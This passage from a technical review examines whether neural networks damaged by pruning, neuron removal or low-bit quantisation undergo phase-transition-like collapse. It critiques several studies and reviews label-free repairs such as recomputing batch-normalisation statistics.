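In this formula, the loss depends on damage and data only through $(p-p_c)\log N$. This is the group's rescaled variable with $\sigma=1$, so the curves would coincide exactly in their analysis. Three of the five fitted exponents are compatible with 1. The other two, at 0.8, are compatible with 1 if $C$ also varies with the damage. If $C$ varies exponentially, the effect is the same as changing $N_0$, and an exponent of 1 with $N_0=8$ stretches the curves by 25%, as does 0.8 with $N_0=1$. The standard BKT exponent of 0.5 fits less well, because with $N_0=1$ it would stretch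 them by 43%.

A gradually changing exponent is therefore a simpler explanation of the crossing and the overlapping curves. If the power laws held for any amount of data, the loss would fall to zero on one side of $p_c$ and grow without limit on the other, so the change would become abrupt with infinite data. But this would not require the growing correlation length of a BKT transition. A network of fixed size also cannot be expected to keep lowering its loss in this way indefinitely as it receives more data.

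### Accuracy and the choice of system size

Accuracy falls from nearly 100% to the chance level of 10% as more neurons are switched off, but too gradually for the group to locate a critical point. They also measured the Binder cumulant, which compares the fourth power of the fluctuations in accuracy with the square of their variance. Where the network fails, the cumulant approaches 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution, and the group suggests that the damaged neurons no longer interact in any meaningful way. But independent guessing could also explain this value, because the network's score on 10,000 test images would then be the sum of many independent right and wrong answers, which has an almost exactly Gaussian distribution.

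The analysis also treats the number of training images as the size of the system, while the number of neurons stays fixed. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) describes the usual approach in the statistical physics of learning, where the numbers of examples and parameters grow together and their ratio is a control parameter, like the temperature of a magnet. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) similarly uses the size of the weight matrix as the system size and treats the amount of data per dimension as a separate parameter. By this standard, Pan and colleagues compare one system under different conditions, not systems of different sizes.

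Adding neurons may not be the right choice either. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that changing a network's width or depth produces a different kind of model, so they enlarge the task and keep the network fixed. They also reject loss and accuracy as order parameters, because both describe a network's answers rather than its internal representation of the data.

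Pan and colleagues tested several widths and depths and found all three regimes each time. With five hidden layers, the boundary between the working and untrainable regimes became sharper as the width increased from 100 to 200. Physicists would expect this sharpening if width were the system size, but the published scaling analysis covers only the number of images. The boundary between the working and failing regimes stabilised as the group added layers, but deeper networks of this kind are hard to train, so the group could not test much greater depths. A scaling analysis in which width and training data grow together would better test whether either boundary is a phase transition.

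## Language models at four, three and two bits

Engineers often quantise language models from sixteen bits per weight to four, and most models still work well. At two bits, common methods produce models that are nearly useless. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the inner workings of four-bit and two-bit models and concluded that they fail in different ways.

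### How much damage one bit does

The researchers mainly used GPTQ, a popular method that needs no retraining. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in turn and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It uses sample text to estimate how each error would affect the layer's output. In this experiment, each group of 128 weights shared a scale.

The $2^b$ values available with $b$ bits divide the range of a group into $2^b-1$ steps. If the steps are equal, the mean squared rounding error grows roughly with the square of their size:

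$$\text{error} \propto \frac{1}{(2^b-1)^2}.$$

*Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the error of plain two-bit rounding on weights from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. After a rotation made the weights nearly Gaussian, the error was 25% of the weights' mean square. From this figure, the formula gives rough error values for three and four bits.

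| Bits per weight | Possible values | Squared error, relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |

Each bit removed multiplies the error by about five, so the error grows about 25-fold between four bits and two. An experiment that tests only four, three and two bits can show that a model fails between two of those settings, but not exactly where, or how steeply its performance drops.

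### Forgotten facts

Zhou and colleagues tested factual recall with Pararel, in which the model completes statements such as "The capital of [X] is". The statements cover 39 kinds of relation. The group ran its main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and checked its findings on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Recall declined gradually as precision was reduced to four bits, and fell to about zero at two.

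The gradual part of the decline was sizeable. Of the 7,777 facts that the original Llama model completed correctly, the four-bit version missed 2,116, or 27%. The other three models missed about 12%. When a four-bit model was wrong, the correct word usually ranked only a few places lower than before and was often still among the model's top five candidates. At two bits, the correct word ranked in the thousands, and the model produced very common words or a full stop instead.

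As a check, the group repeated the analysis with AWQ, which protects the weights that multiply the largest activations. On the 2,116 facts that the four-bit GPTQ model had missed, AWQ models scored 28% at four bits, 18% at three and zero at two. The group also ran Llama-3.1-8B on two broader tests, MMLU (exam questions with four options each) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Test | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
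|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (chance level 25%) | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

Accuracy falls most between three and two bits on MMLU, but between four and three bits on GSM8K, where the model loses four-fifths of its remaining accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems may fall earlier because they need several correct steps. Scoring only the final answer can also make a gradual loss look sudden.

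### Looking inside the models

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For most comparisons, Zhou and colleagues used facts that the four-bit model got wrong, so that both quantised models were giving wrong answers.

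The logit lens is a way to check whether the right answer ever formed inside the model. It takes the hidden state after an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which turns a state into a probability for every token. In the four-bit model, the probability of the right answer rose in the middle and late layers, but less than in the original, and other words overtook it. In the two-bit model, it stayed near zero throughout. The logit lens can miss an answer that a layer stores in a different form from the last layer, so this result needs support from other measurements.

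The group also ran the original and the quantised model on the same sentence, then replaced one hidden state in the quantised model with the original's. If this restores the right answer, the later layers can still use a good state. The four-bit model recovered best when the group replaced the state of the subject's last token in an early layer, a position that earlier research had linked to the recall of facts. The same replacement had almost no effect on the two-bit model.

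A third tool works in the opposite direction, by setting one hidden state at a time to zero and measuring how far the probability of the right answer falls. The four-bit model depended on the same tokens and layers as the original, while the two-bit model had no clear critical points. This difference is weak evidence that the two-bit model's computation had changed, because it gave the right answer almost no probability to begin with, so zeroing any state could lower that probability very little.

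### Attention and gates

Attention divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens read so far. Zhou and colleagues measured the entropy of these weights and divided it by its maximum, so 0 means all the weight is on one token and 1 means an even spread. With eight tokens, putting half the weight on one and sharing the rest equally gives a value of 0.80. The four-bit model stayed close to the original, but the two-bit model had high entropy in every layer, and with AWQ its entropy exceeded 0.80 in the middle and late layers. Its attention also shifted to different tokens.

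In the feed-forward block, gates control how strongly each neuron responds:

$$h=\operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x), \qquad \operatorname{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the block's input and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists neuron by neuron. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, so the sign of $W_{\text{gate}}x$ largely determines whether a neuron is active. At two bits, more than 30% of these signs differed from the original.

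The 30% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many gates are normally negative. If half were negative in both models, unrelated signs would differ 50% of the time, so 30% would mean that some of the pattern had survived. If 80% were negative in both, unrelated signs would differ only 32% of the time. With AWQ, nearly 80% of the signs changed in the middle layers. Random errors around the original values would rarely reverse so many, so the damage probably pushed many gates in a common direction.

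To measure the overlap of active neurons, the group listed the 1% of neurons that responded most strongly in each model and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. This ratio, the Jaccard index, was about 0.1 at two bits. That means the two lists shared about 18% of their neurons, compared with 1% for random lists, so the selection was badly distorted but not random. The block's output had almost nothing in common with the original, with a cosine similarity near zero. In the four-bit model, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, even on missed facts.

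### Comparing whole representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. Its value is high if inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, and it does not change when all the hidden states are rotated. It can therefore detect some information that the logit lens would miss. The four-bit model matched the original layer by layer, but the two-bit model hardly matched it. Some similarity remained in the outputs of whole layers, because residual connections carry the input past the damaged components.

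The group then compared the 50 directions in which the hidden states varied most. The overlap between the quantised and original models was above 0.8 at four bits and near zero at two. They also subtracted the original states from the quantised ones and compared the directions of this error with the original directions. The overlap was about 0.8 at two bits and 0.3 at four. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two-bit error directly interferes with the model's main features.

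But the overlap would be high however those features were lost. If a quantised state contains nothing of the original signal, subtracting the original leaves an error that contains the whole signal with its sign reversed. A model whose states were all zero would have an overlap of exactly 1. The error measurement therefore adds little to the finding that the original directions had disappeared.

### Two failure modes and their repair

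From these results, Zhou and colleagues distinguish two failure modes. In signal degradation, the model still works in the original way, but accumulated errors weaken the signal for the right answer until the model picks another word. In computation collapse, the model's components stop working and destroy the information in the early layers. The group's four-bit models showed the first mode and its two-bit models the second, but the modes describe kinds of damage and are not tied to particular bit widths.

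The three-bit models also showed signal degradation, but one lost most of its accuracy on GSM8K. Even signal degradation can therefore leave a model nearly useless for a particular task.

The group repaired the four-bit models without retraining. In Llama and Mistral, most of the damage came from the first few layers, so the group stored the first two at eight bits per weight, which raised the average to 4.25 bits. In Qwen and Gemma, the damage was spread evenly, so the group gave extra precision to weights whose distribution had unusually many extreme values. It then found the layer with the most confident prediction and multiplied that layer's scores by a constant between 2 and 9, depending on the model.

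| Model | Missed facts recovered with extra bits | After amplification as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34% | 64% |

The four-bit models score zero on this test because the group included only facts that those models had missed. Any change to a model could make some of those answers right, and AWQ recovered 28% of the Llama set without any repair. The percentages also don't count facts that the repair might have made the model forget. Still, 68% is far above 28%, so protecting the early layers helped.

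None of these repairs worked on the two-bit models, and neither did EoRA, which adds a small correction to the weights without training. When the group kept the first layers at higher precision, the hidden states stayed close to the original model's in those layers, then lost almost all similarity once they reached the two-bit layers.

In another test, they quantised Llama's layers to two bits one after another from the first, and left the rest at full precision.

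| Layers at two bits | Accuracy on facts the four-bit model knew | Accuracy on facts it had missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First | 65% | 15% |
| First 2 | 42% | 5% |
| First 3 | 25% | 2.5% |
| First 4 | 11% | 1% |
| First 6 | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Accuracy falls quickly but without a single jump as the number of two-bit layers increases, although Zhou and colleagues describe this damage as instantaneous and irreversible. Counting two-bit layers gives a finer scale of damage than counting bits. Among the questions that the four-bit model answered correctly, each additional two-bit layer removed between a third and three-fifths of the remaining correct answers, and the model still answered 42% correctly with two such layers.

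The damage from two-bit quantisation also varied between components. Quantising only the weights that determine where attention goes left accuracy at 49% on the facts that the four-bit model had missed, while quantising only the feed-forward blocks left it at zero.

### Two-bit models that work

The same Llama model can work at two bits with better rounding. *E8-QAT* (Lei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would average 37.5%.

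| Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% |
| Two bits, GPTQ | 38.0% |
| Two bits, shared codebook, no retraining | 63.4% |
| Two bits, shared codebook, with retraining | 65.1% |

A shared codebook rounds eight weights together. Rounding each weight separately to two bits allows four values per weight, or $4^8 = 65{,}536$ combinations for a group of eight. Many of these combinations represent groups of eight large weights, which are rare. The codebook has the same number of combinations, so it needs almost the same storage, but more of them are close to zero, where most groups lie.

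Sukthanker and colleagues measured how much this can help on the rotated Llama weights. The squared error of two-bit rounding fell from 25% with equal steps to 11.8% with the best four values, and to 8.0% with the best codebook for groups of eight. By the formula above, equal steps would need about 2.7 bits to reach 8%. The damage done by storing weights in two bits therefore depends on the rounding method.

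The same contrast appeared in several models. Without retraining, methods that round each weight separately scored about 29% on seven question-answering tests, the level of random guessing, while codebooks scored about 63 to 66%. Retraining could also prevent the collapse with separate rounding. On Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, separate rounding with retraining scored 57.3%, compared with 61.8% for a codebook without retraining and 71.0% for the original model.

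The effect of compression also depends on the model. Lei and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with two-bit GPTQ. Its score fell only from 73.9% to 70.5% on multiple-choice questions, but from 81.4% to 20.4% on a programming test, where a retrained codebook model scored 80.1%. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of similar size. LLaDA scored lower before compression but overtook Llama at three bits on question answering and at four bits on GSM8K.

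Like the failed repairs, *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) added small corrections to a model, Qwen3-4B, but it trained them to imitate the original model on 10,000 synthetic examples. This recovered accuracy after part of the feed-forward blocks had been quantised to two bits. A small correction may therefore be enough if it is trained, though the damage was less extensive than in the models of Zhou and colleagues.

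*ParetoQ* (2025) provides some independent support for a qualitative change below three bits. It retrained models at several bit widths and found that they stayed close to the original at three bits and above, while their representations changed drastically at two bits and below. This fits the view of Zhou and colleagues that a collapsed model has to be rebuilt. But a model does not have to collapse at two bits, and retraining needs less data when it has a better starting point. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LC-QAT*, began with a good two-bit approximation of groups of weights and outperformed earlier retraining methods with 0.1 to 10% of the training data.

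Experiments can mix bit widths to test averages between whole bits. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) tested versions of DeepSeek's large reasoning model R1 with averages from 2.51 down to 1.58 bits per weight. Performance declined steadily, with no clear collapse point. Yet other reasoning models already showed signs of collapse under three-bit GPTQ. Storing a growing share of Llama-3.1-8B's weights at two bits, and the rest at three, would show how abruptly its performance falls.

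### Uncertainty under compression

A compressed model can also become less certain while its accuracy stays the same. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) measured this in 12 language models with conformal prediction. For each six-option question, the method lists every option that the model's scores do not rule out. The experimenters use one set of questions to choose the cut-off for ruling out an option, so that about 90% of the lists contain the right answer. They then measure uncertainty as the average length of the lists on new questions.

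In the benchmark, uncertainty often grew in a threshold-like way, mostly in experiments with pruning. These used Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the typical size of their inputs. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, the lists of answer options depended on which of two rules the experimenters used. One rule includes every option whose probability exceeds the cut-off, and the other adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches the cut-off.

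| Sparsity | Accuracy | List length, first rule | List length, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| 20% | 87% | 1.16 | 2.72 |
| 30% | 84% | 1.19 | 2.83 |
| 40% | 81% | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| 50% | 59% | 2.24 | 2.82 |

With the first rule, the lists became much longer between 40% and 50% sparsity, but with the second they hardly changed, partly because they were longer than necessary at the start and contained the right answer 99% of the time. On choosing replies in a dialogue, both rules gave a clear jump at the same point. But the series stops at 50%, so a threshold and a smoothly accelerating curve would look much the same. Accuracy on reading comprehension also fell by about 22 percentage points in the last step, so in this case uncertainty did not rise while accuracy stayed stable.

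Rounding only the weights to four bits had little effect on the length of the lists, and the benchmark did not test fewer bits. Rounding the activations as well could do much more harm. With one such method, QuaRot, the average list for Llama-2-7B contained 3.3 options at eight bits, 3.4 at six and 5.7 at four. A model with no information about the answer would need to list an average of 5.4 of the six options to include the right one 90% of the time. The squared rounding error grows about 18-fold between six and four bits, though, so this jump in list length again comes from a very large increase in damage.

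### The limits of retraining

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Compression Laws for Large Language Models*, calculated a "critical compression ratio", beyond which they say no amount of retraining can restore a chosen level of performance. They removed whole components from eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, retrained them on up to 25 million tokens, and fitted the accuracy $A$ with

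$$A=A_0^{\alpha}\,(1+r)^{\beta}\left(1+\frac{1}{D+1}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $A_0$ is the original accuracy, $r$ the fraction removed and $D$ the amount of retraining data. With unlimited data, the last factor becomes 1 and the model can recover at most a share $(1+r)^{\beta}$ of $A_0^{\alpha}$. If the target share is $\sigma$, the critical ratio is therefore

$$r_{\text{critical}}=\sigma^{1/\beta}-1.$$

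For LLaMA-3-8B, $\beta$ is −1.18, which gives a critical ratio of 9% for a target of 90%, 21% for a target of 80%, and 80% for a target of 50%. The formula describes a smooth curve with no breaking point, and the critical ratio is where that curve crosses the chosen target. The critical ratio is also a prediction about unlimited retraining, based on short retraining that adjusted only a small set of added weights.

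The group finds lower critical ratios for larger models on question-answering tasks, but this comparison is not entirely fair because the target is a share of $A_0^{\alpha}$, and $\alpha$ differs between models. If both models originally scored 70%, a nominal target of 80% would require Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model ($\alpha=0.55$), to keep 94% of its accuracy, but LLaMA-3-8B ($\alpha=0.98$) to keep only about 81%.

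Other reported thresholds also vary in steepness and position. *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026), which removes both weights and tokens, reports a 10% loss on language-understanding tasks up to 30% compression and a "sharp" further loss of 25% between 30% and 60%. The second decline is only 2.5 times as steep as the first. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a collapse when pruning removes 95 to 99% of a language model's weights without retraining. Retraining substantially reduced the damage, and a procedure designed for such high sparsity reduced it further. At 99% sparsity, this procedure lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to 19.7, compared with 35.5 for the best standard retraining.

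## Repairing pruned image networks without retraining

Saikumar and Varghese repaired pruned image networks without retraining them or changing any trained weight. Most of their networks classify photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. When magnitude pruning removed 80% of the weights in one step, accuracy fell to about 4% for ResNeXt-101 and 0.9% for ResNet-152. The repair raised these accuracies to 78.9% and 68.2%.

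Saikumar and Varghese report the accuracy before pruning only for two smaller networks, so these best show how complete the repair is. The original scores were 72.0% for MobileNet on ImageNet and 91.6% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 60% | 85.2% | 89.5% |
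| ResNet-20 | 80% | 54.0% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 11.8% | 49.2% |
| MobileNet | 50% | 62.6% | 70.5% |
| MobileNet | 60% | 41.9% | 67.8% |
| MobileNet | 70% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| MobileNet | 80% | 0.1% | 43.4% |

Between 60% and 70% sparsity, MobileNet loses 35 percentage points of accuracy without the repair and 6 with it. The repaired network also begins to fail, but at higher sparsity and less steeply. The sparsity at which the sharp transition occurs therefore depends on something besides the surviving weights.

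### How the signal collapses

These networks use batch normalisation, which keeps activations on a steady scale from layer to layer. A convolutional layer consists of filters, and the outputs of one filter at all positions in the image form a channel. During training, batch normalisation measures the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of images, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these means and variances, and uses the averages once training has ended:

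$$Z=\gamma\,\frac{X-\mu}{\sqrt{v}}+\beta .$$

Here $X$ is a value in the channel before normalisation, $\mu$ and $v$ are the stored mean and variance, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained numbers that set the channel's new scale and offset. Pruning changes $X$ but leaves $\mu$ and $v$ unchanged.

Each value of $X$ is a weighted sum of inputs $h_i$ from the layer before. If the inputs vary independently of one another, then

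$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\sum_i w_i^2\,\operatorname{Var}(h_i).$$

Deleting a weight removes a positive term from this sum, so the variance falls. If it falls from 4 to 1, batch normalisation still divides by the old standard deviation of 2, so the channel's output varies only half as much as before pruning.

The next layer receives this weaker signal, has also lost weights, and again divides by too large a number. If each layer keeps 90% of the variance it should pass on, 25 layers keep $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%. Near the output, the activations are then almost the same for every image, which Saikumar and Varghese call signal collapse. At 90% sparsity, their ResNet-20 predicted the same class for more than 99.4% of the test images, so its 11.8% accuracy came from one fixed answer rather than guessing.

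The derivation assumes that the inputs are independent and have zero mean. ReLU outputs generally do not have zero mean, because they are never negative, but the variance formula does not need that assumption. Independence matters more. For example, if two inputs always have the same value, with a variance of 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.4, they nearly cancel and their sum has a variance of only 0.01. Removing the smaller weight raises the variance to 0.25, whereas with independent inputs it would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.25. In *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026) add the missing covariance term and conclude that pruning can either shrink or distort the variance. In their heavily pruned networks, many channels lost most of their variance.

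The variance also falls more slowly than expected from a simple calculation. If each layer had Gaussian weights and independent inputs, removing the smallest 90% of the weights would leave 44% of the variance per layer, and less than 10% after three layers. In MobileNet at that sparsity, the variance dropped below 10% of its original value only after layer 22. Part of the difference may come from the measure, which pools all the values in a layer. If each channel had a constant output, but the constants differed between channels, the pooled variance would be above zero even though the layer's output would be the same for every image.

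### The repair step by step

The repair, which Saikumar and Varghese call REFLOW, brings the stored statistics up to date:

1. Prune the network and keep the surviving weights fixed.
2. Run 50 batches of 128 training images through it.
3. Measure the mean and variance of $X$ in every channel.
4. Replace $\mu$ and $v$ with these new values, and leave $\gamma$ and $\beta$ alone.

The repair needs 6,400 images, about 0.5% of ImageNet's training set, and no labels. With MobileNet at 80% sparsity, accuracy rose steeply over the first 20 batches and levelled off at about 50 batches. The batches must also be large enough. At 40% and 50% sparsity, small batches gave such poor estimates that the repair lowered accuracy.

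Changing the stored statistics has the same effect as changing some weights. For example, dividing a channel by 1 instead of 2 during batch normalisation has the same effect as doubling every weight in its filter and adjusting the offset to match. But the repair cannot change the weights within a filter relative to one another. The standard ResNet-20 has 688 channels, so the repair sets 1,376 numbers (a mean and a variance for each channel), compared with roughly 27,000 surviving weights at 90% sparsity. None of these numbers depends on the class labels.

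The repair nevertheless raised that network's accuracy from 12% to 49%. The surviving weights, together with the untouched $\gamma$ and $\beta$, must therefore have held much of the information needed to separate the classes, even while accuracy was near chance. When Saikumar and Varghese updated MobileNet's layers from last to first, accuracy rose substantially after only a few layers. When they updated from first to last, it barely rose until they reached the deeper layers. Updating the late layers first could help so much only if a faint signal was already reaching them, which also suggests that the pruned network had kept useful information.

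The repair replaces means and variances together, so these results do not show that shrinking variance caused all of the damage. A wrong mean can also push all of a channel's values below the ReLU's threshold, so that the channel outputs only zeros. Updating only the means in one test and only the variances in another would separate the two effects.

Inaccurate stored means did seem to cause the damage in a different kind of network, a small convolutional one that sorts internet traffic into 34 types. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, removed 80% of each layer and then retrained the network. Its average F1 score over the 34 types fell from 0.54 to 0.27. Even after retraining, the stored means of a few channels in the first normalisation layer were off by up to 0.8 standard deviations. Recomputing the normalisation statistics from unlabelled data reduced the drop in F1 score from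 0.271 to 0.039. This repair recovered less in a fully connected network and on a second dataset.

### Choosing weights and adjusting the survivors

Many recent pruning methods build on Optimal Brain Damage but also adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Saikumar and Varghese tested the two steps separately for three such methods on MobileNet. Choosing which weights to delete with these methods, without adjusting the rest, produced the gain over magnitude pruning mentioned earlier, at most about 2 percentage points. Adjusting the remaining weights produced large gains, which were about as large when magnitude pruning had chosen the weights to delete.

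The adjustment appears to work partly by undoing signal collapse. It raised the variance of the activations in most layers of MobileNet at 80% sparsity, though the variance stayed low in a few deep layers. CHITA, the strongest of the three methods in this test, reached 29.8% accuracy. Magnitude pruning followed by new statistics reached 43.4% without using second derivatives.

The masks from CHITA and from magnitude pruning differed in less than 0.01% of MobileNet's weights, so similar accuracy was to be expected. This suggests a narrower conclusion than the one Saikumar and Varghese draw, which is that the choice of weights to prune plays a limited role. Applying the repair after random pruning, which selects very different weights, would better test how much the choice matters once the statistics are correct.

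### Channels with almost no signal left

New statistics cannot help a filter that has lost all its weights, because its output no longer varies. If a few weights remain, the output still varies with the image but may have little to do with what the filter used to detect. In that case, scaling the output up to its old variance amplifies what is effectively noise to the next layer. Zhan and colleagues argue that this limits simple repairs, because pruning that ranks all weights together can remove nearly all the weights from one channel and few from its neighbour.

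They therefore multiply each channel's surviving weights by its own factor, $\sqrt{v_{\text{old}}/v_{\text{new}}}$, but pull the factor towards 1 if the channel has very little variance left. They then update the batch normalisation statistics. They compared this method with two simpler repairs on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity.

| Network | Undamaged | Pruned | New statistics only | One factor per layer first | Moderated factor per channel first |
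|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 8.2% | 53.7% | 58.8% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 41.0% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.8% | 9.3% | 16.1% | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| VGG-16-BN | 87.4% | 11.9% | 38.9% | 26.5% | 29.6% |

Zhan and colleagues describe REFLOW as the repair with one factor per layer, but Saikumar and Varghese's procedure is closer to recomputing only the batch-normalisation statistics. Compared with that simpler repair, the per-channel repair nearly doubles the accuracy of ResNet-50 but does worse on VGG-16-BN. Zhan and colleagues suggest that VGG-16-BN is harder to repair because it has no residual connections to carry the signal past damaged layers.

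It is odd that the factors make any difference. Tripling all the values in a channel also triples their mean and standard deviation, so a batch normalisation layer with fully updated statistics gives the same output as before. The factors can matter only if the update is incomplete, or if the variance is so small that the constant added to prevent division by zero affects the output.

The update is probably incomplete. In a common default setting, each batch replaces 10% of the running average, so about 12% of the starting value remains after the 20 batches used for the table. If the stored variance starts at 1 and the correct value is 0.01, the network ends up with 0.13, thirteen times the correct value. Rescaling the weights first would bring the correct value closer to the starting value and reduce this error. *Relative Repairability* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026), a related paper with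 the same first author, used 20 batches and the default setting.

This would also explain why the gap between the methods narrowed with more batches, since only 0.5% of the starting value remains after 50 batches. The better scores for moderated factors are therefore weak evidence that amplified noise was the main problem. Computing each mean and variance as a plain average over the same images would show whether moderated factors still score better.

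### How the sparsity is spread over the layers

Two networks with the same overall sparsity can differ greatly in how well they respond to repair. Zhan, Hu and He (2026), in *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability*, compared two rules for dividing the deletions among layers. ERK sets the density of each layer from its shape, while LAMP also takes the sizes of the weights into account. With 90% of the weights removed and the same per-channel repair, ResNet-50 reached 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under LAMP and 70.2% under ERK. But for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ERK did better at every sparsity tested, so neither rule is best in general.

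The choice of rule matters most when the network is close to failing. In *Relative Repairability*, Zhan and colleagues added a rule that removes more weights from layers where repair corrects a larger share of the damage. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy after repair was as follows.

| Sparsity | Same sparsity in every layer | ERK | Rule based on repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.4% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
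| 92.5% | 36.4% | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| 95% | 23.0% | 37.9% | 44.1% |
| 97.5% | 11.9% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

At 97.5% sparsity, every rule left the network's accuracy close to chance (10%). Better allocation can delay the failure to higher sparsity, but at this level either too little useful signal remained or this kind of repair could not restore it.

Pruning a very small layer can cause most of the loss in performance. The first layer of the traffic classifier had 192 weights, under 1% of the total. Pruning every layer equally left it with 38, so nearly half of its 64 filters had no input. When Biswas left that layer unpruned and pruned the others as before, the loss in F1 score fell from 0.271 to 0.013.

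Repair without retraining can also have a sharp transition. On CIFAR-100, Zhan, Hu and He updated the statistics of a DenseNet-121 pruned under LAMP. The network reached 37.8% accuracy at 70% sparsity but only 3.8% at 80%. A version of the per-channel repair that limits each factor to between 0.5 and 2 reached 49.8% and 31.8% respectively, so the network pruned to 80% still contained signal that the statistics update had not recovered. These comparisons also used 20 batches, and an incomplete update may account for part of the gap.

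Retraining can recover much more accuracy than repair. For a network with 92.5% of its weights removed, the best repair reached 26.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a single pass of retraining through the labelled images reached 71.5%. The surviving connections could therefore support far higher accuracy than the repair recovered from their existing values. Another repair without labels might recover more, so the accuracy after repair is only a lower limit on what the surviving weights still contain.

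### Networks without batch normalisation

Signal collapse, as Saikumar and Varghese derive it, requires outdated stored variances. Layer normalisation, which most language models use in some form, recalculates its statistics for every input, so it has no stored statistics to repair. If pruning shrinks all the values in a layer equally, layer normalisation restores their scale. Networks without any normalisation can still lose the signal through the gradual fading that Nguyen and colleagues blamed for the weakness of their deep network.

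Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, measured this kind of fading. They split a layer's output into the part the network would produce for a blank input and the part that depends on the actual image. In networks made by averaging the weights of two trained networks, the second part shrank towards zero with depth, and the constant part dominated. They found the same problem in pruned networks and report that normalising the activations after pruning greatly improved accuracy at high sparsity. For merged networks without batch normalisation, an earlier method inserts new batch normalisation layers and sets them from measured activations. Qu and Horvath also tested pruning on ConvNeXt-T, an image network that uses layer normalisation, so these repairs are not limited to networks trained with batch normalisation.

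The results for language models are mixed. In *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescaled the surviving weights so that each row and column of a weight matrix regained roughly its original spread. After magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity, this changed the models' perplexity (lower is better) as follows.

| Model | Original | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
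|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.1 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.1 | 310.7 | 735.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9 | 395.4 | 174.2 |

Rescaling helped five of the nine models in the full comparison and harmed four. It was more reliable when Wanda had chosen which weights to prune, improving seven models, but those models had lost much less performance before rescaling. None of the models that magnitude pruning had damaged most came close to its original perplexity.

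This correction uses only the weights, but the inputs to a language model's layers differ greatly in size. A small weight on a very large input can affect the output more than its size suggests, so restoring the spread of the weights may not restore the spread of the activations. *Prune&Comp* (2025) instead measures activations on a small set of texts. It removes whole layers from a language model and multiplies the input to the layer that follows by a single factor, to compensate for the growth in the hidden state that the removed layers would have produced. For models with individual weights removed, a closer parallel to REFLOW would be to measure each neuron's activations before and after pruning and correct their mean and variance. A large recovery would show that much of the damage was the same kind as in the image networks. A failure would be harder to interpret, as it is for the two-bit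 language models where repair failed, because a different correction might still work.

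## Are the sharp drops phase transitions?

A phase transition requires a control parameter and a measured quantity, and sparsity and accuracy can usually serve as these. The change must also become sharper as the system grows and follow a scaling rule that holds across sizes. Testing this requires comparing networks of very different sizes, which few of these experiments have done.

Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, tested the widest range of sizes. They added noise to the images given to classifiers, without altering the networks, and measured how abruptly accuracy fell.

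| Experiment | What is varied | Retrained? | What is measured | Sizes compared | What was fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
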